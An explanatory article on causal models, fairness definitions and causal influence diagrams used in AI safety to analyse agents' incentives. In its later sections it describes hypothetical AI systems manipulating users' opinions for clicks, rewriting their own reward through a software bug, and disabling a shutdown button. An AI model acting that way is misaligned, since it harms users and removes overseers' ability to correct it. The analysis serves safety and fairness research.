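# Causal Inference and Fairness Researchers in AI Safety

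## What do causal inference, fairness research and AI safety each study?

Causal inference is the study of what would happen if something were changed. For example, researchers try to determine whether a drug lowers blood pressure, not just whether people who take it have lower blood pressure. Algorithmic fairness research examines how automated decisions about loans, jobs or policing treat different groups of people, and who is accountable for those decisions. AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misaligned goals, loss of human control or misuse. The three fields began separately and hold mostly separate meetings, but AI safety has drawn methods and some researchers from the other two.

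### Structural causal models

Much of the technical exchange between the fields relies on structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a random term, which stands for everything the modeller has left out. The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

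Take a company that uses a tool to screen job applicants. Half the applicants are women. Half of each group has a degree, and gender does not affect who has one. The tool accepts men with degrees and women without them. It is an absurd rule, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The graph has three variables and two arrows:

Gender → Decision ← Degree

Gender and Degree are each set by a separate random term, in effect a coin flip. Decision's function returns "accept" for a man with a degree or a woman without one, and "reject" otherwise. The graph holds less information than the functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that arrows show which variables depend on which others, but not the form of the dependence. A tool that accepted only men with degrees would have the same graph.

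An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to a chosen value x, regardless of what would normally cause it. To model this, researchers replace the function for X with the constant x and leave every other function unchanged, which removes the arrows into X from the graph. Intervening on a variable therefore differs from observing it. Every man the tool accepts has a degree, so we can infer a man's education from his acceptance. If a manager overrides the tool and accepts all the men, only half of the accepted men have degrees, and we can infer nothing about a man's education from his acceptance. Randomised trials also intervene in this way. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes a drug for high blood pressure, but assigning the drug by coin flip removes those arrows from the graph.

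A counterfactual is what would have happened in a single case if one variable had been different and the random terms had stayed the same. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) describe how to calculate it in three steps, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose the tool has accepted a woman without a degree. The first step, abduction, infers her random terms from the known facts, in this case that the coin flip behind Degree came up "no". The second, action, replaces the function for Gender with the constant "man". The third, prediction, runs the remaining functions again with the same coin flip. The result is a man without a degree, whom the tool rejects.

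### Three definitions of fairness

The simplest idea of a fair algorithm is one that doesn't use sensitive attributes such as race or gender. Kusner and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using the example of an insurer that prices car policies by predicted accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses only the car's colour will overcharge members of that race. An insurer that uses both colour and race can separate the two reasons for owning a red car, and in a linear model the resulting price depends only on aggressiveness.

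Fairness researchers have therefore proposed definitions that look at what the algorithm does. Demographic parity requires the same distribution of decisions in each group. For a yes-or-no decision Ŷ and a sensitive attribute A with two values, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Anyone with a table of applicants and decisions can check it, and no causal model is necessary.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, applies to individuals. A decision is fair in this sense if changing a person's sensitive attribute would not have changed it. Write Ŷ(a) for the decision after an intervention that sets the attribute to a, and X for everything else observed about the person. The definition then requires, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

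P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides of the equation condition on the same person's actual features and differ only in the intervention. The definition implies that any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect, directly or through other variables.

The hiring tool pulls the two definitions apart.

| Applicant | Decision | Decision had the applicant's gender been different |
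|---|---|---|
| Man with a degree | Accept | Reject |
| Man without a degree | Reject | Accept |
| Woman with a degree | Reject | Accept |
| Woman without a degree | Accept | Reject |

The tool accepts half the men and half the women, so it satisfies demographic parity, but changing any person's gender would reverse its decision about them. An auditor who compared only the acceptance rates would miss this.

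Specialists have disagreed about how much demographic parity and counterfactual fairness differ. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm with demographic parity needs only a trivial modification to become counterfactually fair, which would make the newer definition largely redundant. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, rejected the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* and gave a less contrived counterexample than the hiring tool. Suppose a predictor scores each applicant relative to the average and spread of the applicant's own group. The two groups then have identical distributions of scores. But the predictor is counterfactually fair only if each person would have held the same relative position in the other group,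 which data on actual people cannot show, because nobody appears in both groups. The hiring tool alone refutes the claim that parity implies counterfactual fairness. It also casts doubt on the word "trivial", because any fixed rule that ignored gender would have to reverse the tool's decision for half of the applicants.

The claim is partly right in the other direction. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of university admissions without confounding, meaning that no hidden common cause links the variables. With a common cause, the implication can fail. Suppose an insurer sets prices by region of birth, and region influences which religion people grow up in. Changing one customer's religion would not change their price, yet average prices differ between religions. Kusner and colleagues' reply to such cases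 is that whatever causes a sensitive attribute should normally be treated as sensitive too.

A finding of counterfactual unfairness is only as reliable as the causal model behind it. Models with different functions can fit the same observations, and even the same experiments, but give different answers about what would have happened to a particular person. Kusner and colleagues accept that such functions are in general impossible to falsify and call for treating them as provisional conjectures.

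Path-specific fairness relaxes the demand that the sensitive attribute have no effect. In a graph, a path is a series of connected arrows, and a path-specific effect is the part of one variable's effect on another that travels along chosen causal paths. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, motivate the idea with a case at the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate programmes rejected women more often than men. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Gender can affect admission directly, if the committee treats women differently, or through the choice of department. They regard the effect through department choice as fair. Under their definition, a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had the sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only.

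For a woman who applied to a selective department, the calculation keeps her choice of department fixed and tests whether the committee would have made the same decision about a man with her application. Plain counterfactual fairness would let the choice of department change too, since as a man she might have applied elsewhere. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that the two definitions are equivalent if every path counts as unfair. The hiring example has only one path from gender to the decision, a direct one, so the tool also fails the path-specific test unless someone is willing to call that path fair.

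The mathematics doesn't determine which paths are fair. Someone who believes that schools and universities steer women away from the less selective departments could accept both the data and Chiappa and Gillam's graph and still call the path through department choice unfair. The model is still useful because it makes clear where they disagree with people who consider that path fair.

### Where the three fields come from

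Causal inference is the oldest of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces causal modelling to the statistical revolution of the 1920s and especially to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. Economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers developed it further. Two particularly influential books are Pearl's *Causality* and one by the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Causal inference researchers publish in statistics, economics and philosophy journals and at computer science meetings such as the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

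Fairness research has a much clearer centre, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). It grew out of more than four years of workshops where machine learning researchers discussed the subject. The first full conference was held at New York University's law school in February 2018, under the name FAT*. The conference announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 participants, including social scientists and lawyers as well as computer scientists. FAccT (2026) reports a record 985 submissions that year and 325 accepted papers. Of the accepted papers, 115 listed evaluation as their main area, more than any other. This area covers audits of data, models and systems, as well as the methods behind them.

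FAccT takes a sociotechnical view, in which a system includes the people, organisations and institutions around the technology. Its 2027 call for papers lists "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" and value alignment among its topics, and rules out work that lacks deep engagement with the social side of computing or deals only with "purely hypothetical concerns". A study of how a hospital handles a diagnostic model's failures would fit easily, but a theorem about a future agent that resists shutdown probably would not.

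The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) also began in February 2018, three weeks before FAT*, and covered both fairness and safety from the start. AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists a session on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, followed directly by one on bias and fairness with the same chair. The sponsors included DeepMind's ethics unit, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the last two both concerned with threats to human survival. AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024) lists the ninth meeting for Malmö in October 2026.

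Fairness research is a large part of AI ethics, which studies accountability and the harms of AI in use, such as injustice and bias. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have argued, sometimes bitterly, over which harms deserve attention.

The worry behind AI safety dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing remarked that machines might think more intelligently than people (quoted in Carey, Fox and Everitt, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, 2023). AI safety became a research programme within mainstream machine learning much later. The paper usually treated as the landmark is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It turned a broad concern into problems that a machine learning researcher could work on. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told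 it that vases matter, or switch off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess.

Much AI safety research now takes place in AI companies and in nonprofit organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models. Safety researchers publish at machine learning conferences, but much of their work appears without formal peer review in company reports, on organisations' websites or on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. People who come from statistics or law may find both the subject and these practices unfamiliar.

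### Three kinds of path into safety research

"A path from fairness research into AI safety" can mean that an idea moves from one field to the other, that a researcher changes topic, or that a researcher changes jobs. Each can happen without the others, and each leaves different evidence.

Researchers can use a definition or method from another field without anyone changing fields, and papers and their references show when this happens. In *Agent Incentives*, for example, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) cite the work on counterfactual fairness when they analyse which changes in the world an optimal decision responds to. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decision and the utility the agent maximises.

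Reading a researcher's publications in order shows when they took up a new topic. Ryan Carey spoke at the first AIES about "incorrigibility", a failure to accept human correction, which is a safety topic. Four years later, Carey co-wrote a fairness paper, *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022). Carey moved from safety to fairness, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone with publications in both fields started in fairness.

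A change of job means a new employer or a new post, as shown by affiliations and career histories. A researcher can change jobs without changing topic. For example, a fairness researcher may join an AI company and continue auditing models for bias. Researchers can also write joint papers across the two fields without changing employer. Silvia Chiappa, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, listed DeepMind as an affiliation on both that paper and the 2018 paper about path-specific fairness. Tom Everitt, who works on agents' incentives, was also at DeepMind.

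## How does a causal influence diagram show an agent's incentives?

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision that shows what the decision-maker knows, what they can choose and what they hope to gain. Such diagrams come from decision analysis, which aims to help people choose better, as Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out the method in the 1980s. An oil company, for example, could draw a diagram to decide whether a geological survey is worth its price.

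Everitt and colleagues reversed this use in *Agent Incentives*. They assume training has made a system good at some objective, and use the diagram to predict what the system will do. If survey data would help the company choose where to drill, a system trained to choose drilling sites will use the data whenever it has them. By the same reasoning, a system that can raise its score by manipulating people may well do so.

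### What the diagram contains

A causal influence diagram has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision is an information link. It means that the agent knows the variable at the arrow's start, called an observation, when it decides. Every other arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

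The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. Here is a version with one extra node, the label:

- Original opinion → Profile, Later opinion
- Profile → Label, Post
- Label → Post
- Post → Later opinion, Click
- Later opinion → Click

Post is the decision and Click is the utility. The system cannot see the user's original opinion, but it has a profile based on the user's past behaviour. It also has a label, an advertising category the platform computes from the profile alone, with some random error. The post can change the user's opinion, and both the post and the changed opinion affect whether the user clicks.

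The graph doesn't show how strongly one variable affects another. A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds this information by giving each node a function and a random term, as in a structural causal model. Only the decision starts without a function. The agent supplies one by adopting a policy, a rule that turns observations into a choice. Once the agent has a policy, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions and counterfactuals work in the usual way. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total utility.

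Many SCIMs fit the same graph. An incentive belongs to a particular SCIM, and a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one SCIM that fits it has that incentive. Everitt and colleagues restrict their theorems to diagrams with a single decision, such as a classifier's prediction or a single recommendation. The theorems also cover a longer task if the modeller treats the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

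### Which observations can matter

The label in the example looks useless because the system already has the profile from which the platform computed it. D-separation makes this kind of judgement precise by testing whether information can flow between two variables in a graph, given the values of certain others.

Take a path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Knowing a set of variables Z closes the path if either of these holds:

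- The path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, and B is in Z.
- The path contains a collider A → B ← C, and neither B nor anything downstream of B is in Z.

Under the collider rule, knowing a shared effect opens the path between its causes. For example, a step counter shows a high number if its wearer walked a lot or if its software overcounts. These causes are unrelated, but someone who sees a high number and then learns that the software overcounts should think a long walk less likely. If Z closes every path between two variables, then Z d-separates them, and neither gives any information about the other beyond what Z already provides.

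An observation is requisite if it is not d-separated from the utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. The profile is requisite because the system observes neither opinion, which leaves the path Profile ← Original opinion → Later opinion → Click open. The label is nonrequisite because every path from it to Click is blocked at Profile or Post.

The minimal reduction of the graph is what remains after deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations. In the example, this removes only Label → Post. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. They take any optimal policy and give it a fixed value in place of each nonrequisite observation. Expected utility stays the same because of the d-separation.

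### Incentives to use information

A variable has value of information if the agent could get more expected utility by observing it before deciding. This value is the difference between the best achievable expected utility in two versions of the model, one with an information link from the variable to the decision and one without it. Carey gives the example of a player who earns one unit of utility for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. The player can expect 0.5 without seeing the coin and 1 after seeing it, so the coin's value of information is 0.5.

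Theorem 9 in *Agent Incentives* gives a graphical test for value of information. A graph admits value of information for a variable X if and only if X is a requisite observation once the graph includes a link from X to the decision. The test doesn't apply to variables downstream of the decision, because adding the link would create a loop.

This criterion and the three below are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a criterion rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has it. Completeness means that if the criterion doesn't rule out the incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. No test that uses only the graph can do better, but a given system may still lack an incentive that the criterion allows.

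Earlier researchers had proved that Theorem 9 is sound. Completeness was harder to prove because an open path shows only that X and the utility can be statistically related, and the agent gains only if knowing X improves its best decision. Everitt and colleagues therefore construct a model in which knowing X does improve the decision. A hidden coin flip is +1 or −1, and the agent gets utility 1 for matching it and −1 for choosing the opposite. If the open path has no colliders, the observation reveals the flip. If it has colliders, there are several hidden flips, and each collider reveals only whether two neighbouring flips agree. The agent can still work out the flip it needs by multiplying its observations. Two other groups, both including the causal inference researcher Elias Bareinboim, independently found the same completeness result.

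A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision in some case when that variable is changed. Write D for the decision, ε for the values of all the random terms, and D_x for the decision after the intervention do(X = x). The definition requires that for every optimal policy there are some x and ε with

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

The policy stays fixed here, and only its output may change. Designers want a shutdown button to have a response incentive, so that pressing it changes what the system does. A response incentive on race or gender would be a warning sign of unfairness.

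By Theorem 12, a graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to the decision. The soundness proof uses an optimal policy that depends only on requisite observations. If no such path exists, changing X cannot affect anything this policy uses, so at least one optimal policy ignores X. The completeness proof uses the coin-flip model again. Setting X to zero removes the signal the agent relies on. Under any policy, the resulting decision is unrelated to the original hidden flip and would score 0 on average. With the signal intact, an optimal policy always matches the flip and scores 1. The two decisions must therefore differ in some case, so every optimal policy responds to X.

 

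A response incentive exists only if every optimal policy responds to the variable, so some optimal policies may respond to it even without a response incentive. For example, a recommender could use the label to choose between two equally clickable posts without performing any worse.

A variable can have value of information or a response incentive without having both. Carey's unseen coin has value of information but no response incentive, because no information about its state reaches the player. Now suppose the recommender could observe the user's original opinion, and that upbringing affects clicks only by shaping this opinion. Upbringing would then have no value of information, because learning about it would not help the recommender get clicks. It could still have a response incentive, since a different upbringing would have produced a different opinion, and the recommender might then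 have chosen a different post.

### Incentives to control

A variable has value of control if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing how that variable behaves. The agent may replace the variable's function with any other function of the same direct causes and random term. Write U for total utility and U_g for total utility after the replacement g. The variable has positive value of control if

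max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g],

where π ranges over policies. In Carey's game, a player who controlled the coin could make it land heads every time and always guess heads, so the value of control is also 0.5.

A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node (Theorem 16). If there is no such path, an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations gains nothing from any change to X. If there is a path, Everitt and colleagues build a model where controlling X has positive value. In the simplest case, every variable on the path copies the one before it, so switching X from 0 to 1 raises utility by 1. If the path runs through the decision, controlling X instead improves the information that reaches the agent.

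The player would benefit from controlling the coin, but guessing does not move it. An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent's decision can influence the variable. A variable has this incentive if, under every optimal policy, the agent's influence on that variable affects the utility it obtains. In a later Alignment Forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea by imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through a variable X and one that has all the remaining effects. If changing the first copy alone changes the agent's utility, X has an instrumental control incentive.

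In symbols, X_d is the value that X would have had if the decision had been d, and U_{X_d} is the utility with X set to that value and the actual decision left in place. For every optimal policy, and given the same observations, the definition requires

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

By Theorem 18, a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X or ends at X. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so the two expectations are equal. If there is such a path, the incentive arises when every variable on it copies the one before it. The best decision is then 1, which gives utility 1, but giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces the utility to 0.

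Applied to the recommender, the four criteria give these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Profile | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Label | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Later opinion | Not defined | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |

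The system would benefit if users arrived with opinions better suited to its objective, but it can influence only the opinions they hold after seeing its posts.

### The recommender in numbers

Whether the system has this incentive depends on the numbers. Suppose every user starts out calm. A neutral post keeps the user calm and gets a click with probability 0.5. A polarising post makes the user angry and gets a click with probability 0.7. If the user had stayed calm, that probability would have been 0.4.

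The optimal policy is to polarise, since 0.7 is more than 0.5. The test for an instrumental control incentive is to keep the polarising post but hold the user's opinion at calm, the value it would have had after a neutral post. Expected utility then falls from 0.7 to 0.4. This change means there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

A related test, which Everitt, Fox and colleagues credit to Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, is whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. Here it would, because if users stayed calm whatever they saw, the system would choose the neutral post by 0.5 to 0.4. The system therefore polarises because doing so makes users angry.

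The two tests don't always agree. The next table changes only the probability that a calm user would click on a polarising post.

| Click probability from a calm user | Instrumental control incentive on opinion? | Best post if users always stayed calm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Yes | Neutral |
| 0.6 | Yes | Polarising |
| 0.7 | No | Polarising |
| 0.8 | Yes | Polarising |

At 0.6, anger brings in extra clicks, but the system would polarise even without them. At 0.8, anger reduces clicks, yet the incentive remains because the definition requires only that the two utilities differ. An instrumental control incentive is therefore weaker evidence of manipulation than its name suggests. It shows that the system's influence on opinion affects its score, but not that the system gains from this influence or chooses its posts because of it.

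### How the definitions changed

The earliest version of the theory had a broader notion of incentive. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) defined "observation incentives" and "intervention incentives", which correspond to positive value of information and positive value of control. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that these definitions include things an agent cannot bring about. Under these definitions, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

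They therefore introduced response incentives and control incentives, which account for what the agent can detect and influence. The 2021 paper kept all four concepts but returned to the older names for value of information and value of control, and renamed control incentives "instrumental control incentives". Its formal definition doesn't explain the hypothetical decision d. The 2020 version makes clear that d is an alternative to the decision the agent takes, as in the calculation above.

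Value of control is still useful for safety because a designer's diagram may be wrong about what the agent can influence. The 2019 preprint cites a demonstration that certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game make it run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use such a bug to rewrite its own reward. A designer who didn't know about the bug would draw no path from the agent's actions to the reward mechanism. The diagram would then rule out an instrumental control incentive on the mechanism, but it would still show that controlling it would be valuable.

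None of these concepts covers side effects. In the 0.7 row of the table, the system makes every user angry, but their anger doesn't affect its clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive. Carey's thesis adds "impact incentives" for such cases. They concern the variables an agent will influence, whether that influence helps it gain utility or is only a by-product. Both kinds of influence matter to someone worried about polarisation.

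### What the graph cannot settle

The graphical criteria are more useful for ruling incentives out than for finding them. If a graph has no path from the decision through opinion to utility, then no choice of numbers can create an instrumental control incentive on opinion. If the path exists, the incentive may be large, tiny or absent. The criteria don't distinguish a drop from 0.7 to 0.4 from a drop from 0.7 to 0.699. Everitt and colleagues accept that their results don't help to compare the strength of incentives, but they reply that not relying on the numbers lets them draw firm conclusions when nobody knows them.

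The 2019 preprint gives another reply to the charge that graphs overestimate incentives. Christopher Meek had proved in 1995 that when a graph permits two variables to be dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions. Everitt and colleagues suggested that a similar result probably holds for incentives. It doesn't hold for value of information. Suppose the profile shows whether a user will click on a polarising post with probability 0.65 or 0.75, while every user clicks on a neutral post with probability 0.5. The system should show the polarising post in both cases, so the profile is worthless to it, and small changes to the probabilities don't alter this. The suggestion is more plausible for instrumental control incentives, which disappear only when two expected utilities are exactly equal.

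All the results also depend on having the right graph. *Agent Incentives* answers that many causal relationships follow directly from how designers build the agent and its objective. The 2019 preprint adds that the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several possible graphs. These are good answers for the arrows that designers control, such as what the system observes and what earns it reward. But whether posts change people's opinions depends on the people, and a designer who leaves out that arrow will wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to manipulate people.

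Data from the running system may not show which incentives an agent has. In the worked example, polarising posts always make users angry, so the platform has no data on how a calm user responds to one. Its records contain the 0.7 but not the 0.4, and they would fit equally well if anger made no difference. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows this more generally with two diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy but different incentives.

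Experiments can help only up to a point. When users differ in how they react, the definition combines a user's response to a polarising post with the opinion the same user would have had after a neutral one. The result then depends, like counterfactual fairness, on assumptions that no experiment could test, as Carey acknowledges.

A missing incentive can also be falsely reassuring. Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive to control one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. For example, a recommender might have no incentive to change people's opinions but a strong one to lengthen their visits to the site. If the posts that keep people on the site also polarise them, the recommender will change their opinions anyway.

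Some situations do not fit into a single graph. The 2019 preprint analyses a question-answering system that earns reward when its predictions come true. It could profit from a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a forecast of bankruptcy that scares off a company's investors. Stuart Armstrong proposed a coin flip as a remedy. If the coin lands heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero; if it lands tails, nobody reads the answer and the reward depends on its accuracy. The system therefore never has both a way to influence the world and a reason to do so.

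The preprint uses two diagrams to show this, one for each result of the coin flip, because a single diagram would have to include both the arrow from the answer to the world and the arrow from the world to the reward. The path criterion could not then rule out the incentive. The preprint acknowledges that influence diagrams are poorly suited to cases where one variable determines the structure of the rest.

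Single-decision diagrams can also miss incentives that arise when several components learn together. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which an actor chooses actions to get high scores from a critic, and the critic learns to predict the actual reward. The actor's objective is the score, which doesn't depend on the state that its action produces, so by the criterion, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on that state. But as the critic's scores come to reflect the actual reward, the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

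Finally, the definitions describe optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The 2019 preprint calls perfect rationality an assumption that is "almost always unrealistic", but defends it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. On this view, the theory identifies the behaviour that training pushes a system towards, even if the system hasn't reached it. This is a reasonable defence of using the theory to anticipate problems, but it gives less support to treating the theory as a guarantee. A weak recommender may never learn that polarising posts increase its reward, and a badly trained one may respond to the label even though the label is useless.

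## How did methods for measuring unfairness become safety methods?

A hiring decision may depend on an applicant's gender directly, or only through qualifications that differ between men and women. A recommender's posts may get clicks because people like them, or because the posts change people's opinions. Fairness and safety researchers use the same mathematics to measure how much of an effect travels along a particular causal path. Judea Pearl set out this mathematics in a 2001 paper on direct and indirect effects.

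*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) illustrates the idea with smoking. Suppose smoke causes lung cancer but nicotine does not, and nicotine affects health in other ways. Someone who wears a nicotine patch then gets as much nicotine as a smoker but has a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer.

Write Y for health, M for lung cancer, a for smoking and a′ for not smoking. The patch wearer's health is Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome under smoking except that lung cancer takes the value it would have had without smoking. The total effect of smoking splits into two parts:

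- Direct effect: E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]
- Indirect effect through lung cancer: E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))]

Lung cancer is a mediator here, meaning that it carries part of the effect. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues note that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to an indirect effect of the agent's decision on its utility, with the controlled variable as the mediator.

### Counterfactual fairness and response incentives

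Counterfactual fairness is the simplest case because it counts every path from the sensitive attribute to the decision. Theorem 14 in *Agent Incentives* shows that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive.

To prove this, suppose first that the attribute has no response incentive. Then at least one optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes. The probabilities of its decisions therefore don't change either, so this policy is counterfactually fair.

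Suppose that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair. This doesn't immediately rule out a response incentive, because the definition of fairness compares the probabilities of decisions. For example, a policy could toss a coin for each applicant and accept men on heads and women on tails. Everyone has an even chance of being accepted, so the policy is counterfactually fair. But for any given toss, changing the applicant's gender reverses the decision.

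Everitt and colleagues therefore remove the randomness. For each possible observation, they list the decisions the fair policy might take, and define a new policy that always takes the one that comes first in a fixed order. The new policy is still optimal, since an optimal policy randomises only between equally good decisions. Because the original policy was fair, changing the attribute does not change the list, provided that every value of the attribute has some chance of occurring whatever values the other random terms take. The new policy therefore makes the same decision before and after the change, and one such optimal policy is enough to rule out a response incentive.

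A directed path from the attribute to the decision makes counterfactual unfairness possible, as Kusner and colleagues showed, but Theorem 14 picks out the cases where an optimal predictor cannot avoid it. Everitt and colleagues' example is a university that predicts applicants' grades:

- Race → High school
- High school → Education, Predicted grade
- Education → Grade
- Gender → Predicted grade
- Grade, Predicted grade → Accuracy

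Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences how good their education is. Gender influences neither, but it is an input to the predictor. Both attributes have a directed path to the prediction, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that two racial groups are equally large. One attends school A, whose students go on to average 70, and the other attends school B, whose students average 60. The university trains the predictor to minimise its mean squared error. The best prediction for each applicant is their school's average, so changing an applicant's race would change their school and move the prediction by 10 points. Race therefore has a response incentive. Gender has none, because it does not help predict grades and the best predictor does not use it.

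If the university removes the school from the inputs, the response incentive on race disappears. The best prediction is then 65 for everyone, which is on average 5 points too low for students from school A and 5 points too high for students from school B. The mean squared error rises by 5² = 25.

That increase results from making the predictor counterfactually fair in this example. Giving the predictor each applicant's race would reverse the increase, so race now has value of information, which it lacked when the school was an input. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking for this because other inputs may turn out to correlate with race. If the university later added postcodes, for instance, an accurate predictor might use them to infer which school an applicant attended.

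A response incentive on a shutdown button is desirable because no optimal system can then ignore the button. Under the graphical criterion, the system must receive the button's signal, and the signal must be a requisite observation, so pressing the button must change which decision earns the most utility.

The concept of a response incentive fits shutdown less well than fairness. Any effect of race on a decision may be a concern, but a shutdown button should have one particular effect. The definition requires only that the decision change in some case, so a system that reacted to the button by disabling it would also have a response incentive.

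### Unfair predictions from fair labels

Ideas also moved from safety to fairness. Ashurst and colleagues used influence diagrams to explain why a model can be more unfair than the data it learned from. In their diagrams, the prediction is the decision, and the utility comes from the loss function, which scores the model's errors during training.

They compare the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average labels, the outcomes that the model learns to predict. The difference is the introduced total variation:

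ITV = |E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0)| − |E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0)|,

where Y is the label, Ŷ the prediction and A the sensitive attribute. A positive value means that the model has widened the gap.

In one example, a model predicts from applicants' degrees whether they will pass a hiring test. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Among the applicants, 80% of men and 20% of women studied maths, so their pass rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A model that minimises squared error predicts 0.51 or 0.49 and reproduces this gap. If the loss function counts only whether each yes-or-no prediction is right, the best model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the gap between men and women to 60 points.

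A better loss function doesn't always solve the problem. With squared error, the best prediction is the average label given the inputs. Ashurst and colleagues prove that an optimal model that predicts this average can widen the gap only if the sensitive attribute has value of information. They check for this with the same graphical test as in *Agent Incentives*.

Their example is a music course with a final test that men and women pass equally often. The model's only input is the result of an initial test that is biased against women. Among students with high aptitude, all the men pass the initial test but only 90% of the women do. Among students with low aptitude, 5% of each gender pass it. In the final test, 95% of students with high aptitude pass, and 5% of those with low aptitude do. If half of each gender has high aptitude, the best predictions are as follows.

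| Student | Predicted chance of passing, gender unknown | Predicted chance of passing, gender known |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Man who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who failed the initial test | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Man who failed the initial test | 0.095 | 0.050 |

Without gender as an input, the model's average prediction is 0.48 for women and 0.52 for men, although 50% of each group pass. With gender as an input, the model can correct for the bias in the initial test, and both averages are 0.50. As with car colour and insurance prices, leaving out the sensitive attribute makes the predictions less fair.

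Revealing the attribute has drawbacks too. Women who passed the initial test get a slightly lower score than before, and Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that these women may find this unfair. If the school then accepts everyone with a score above 0.5, the gap returns, because more men than women passed the initial test.

Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that met their graphical conditions for each type of loss, to see how often such gaps occur. The optimal predictor widened the gap by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models when the loss counted only right and wrong answers, and in 16% when the loss made the average label the best prediction. Meeting the conditions is therefore a reason to examine a model, but weak evidence that it is unfair. The percentages depend on how the random models were built and may differ for real data.

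Unfairness can also move from one path to another. Suppose human reviewers give maths and statistics degrees the same score of 5, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model that sees only the degree learns to imitate these scores. Since 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, it gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4.

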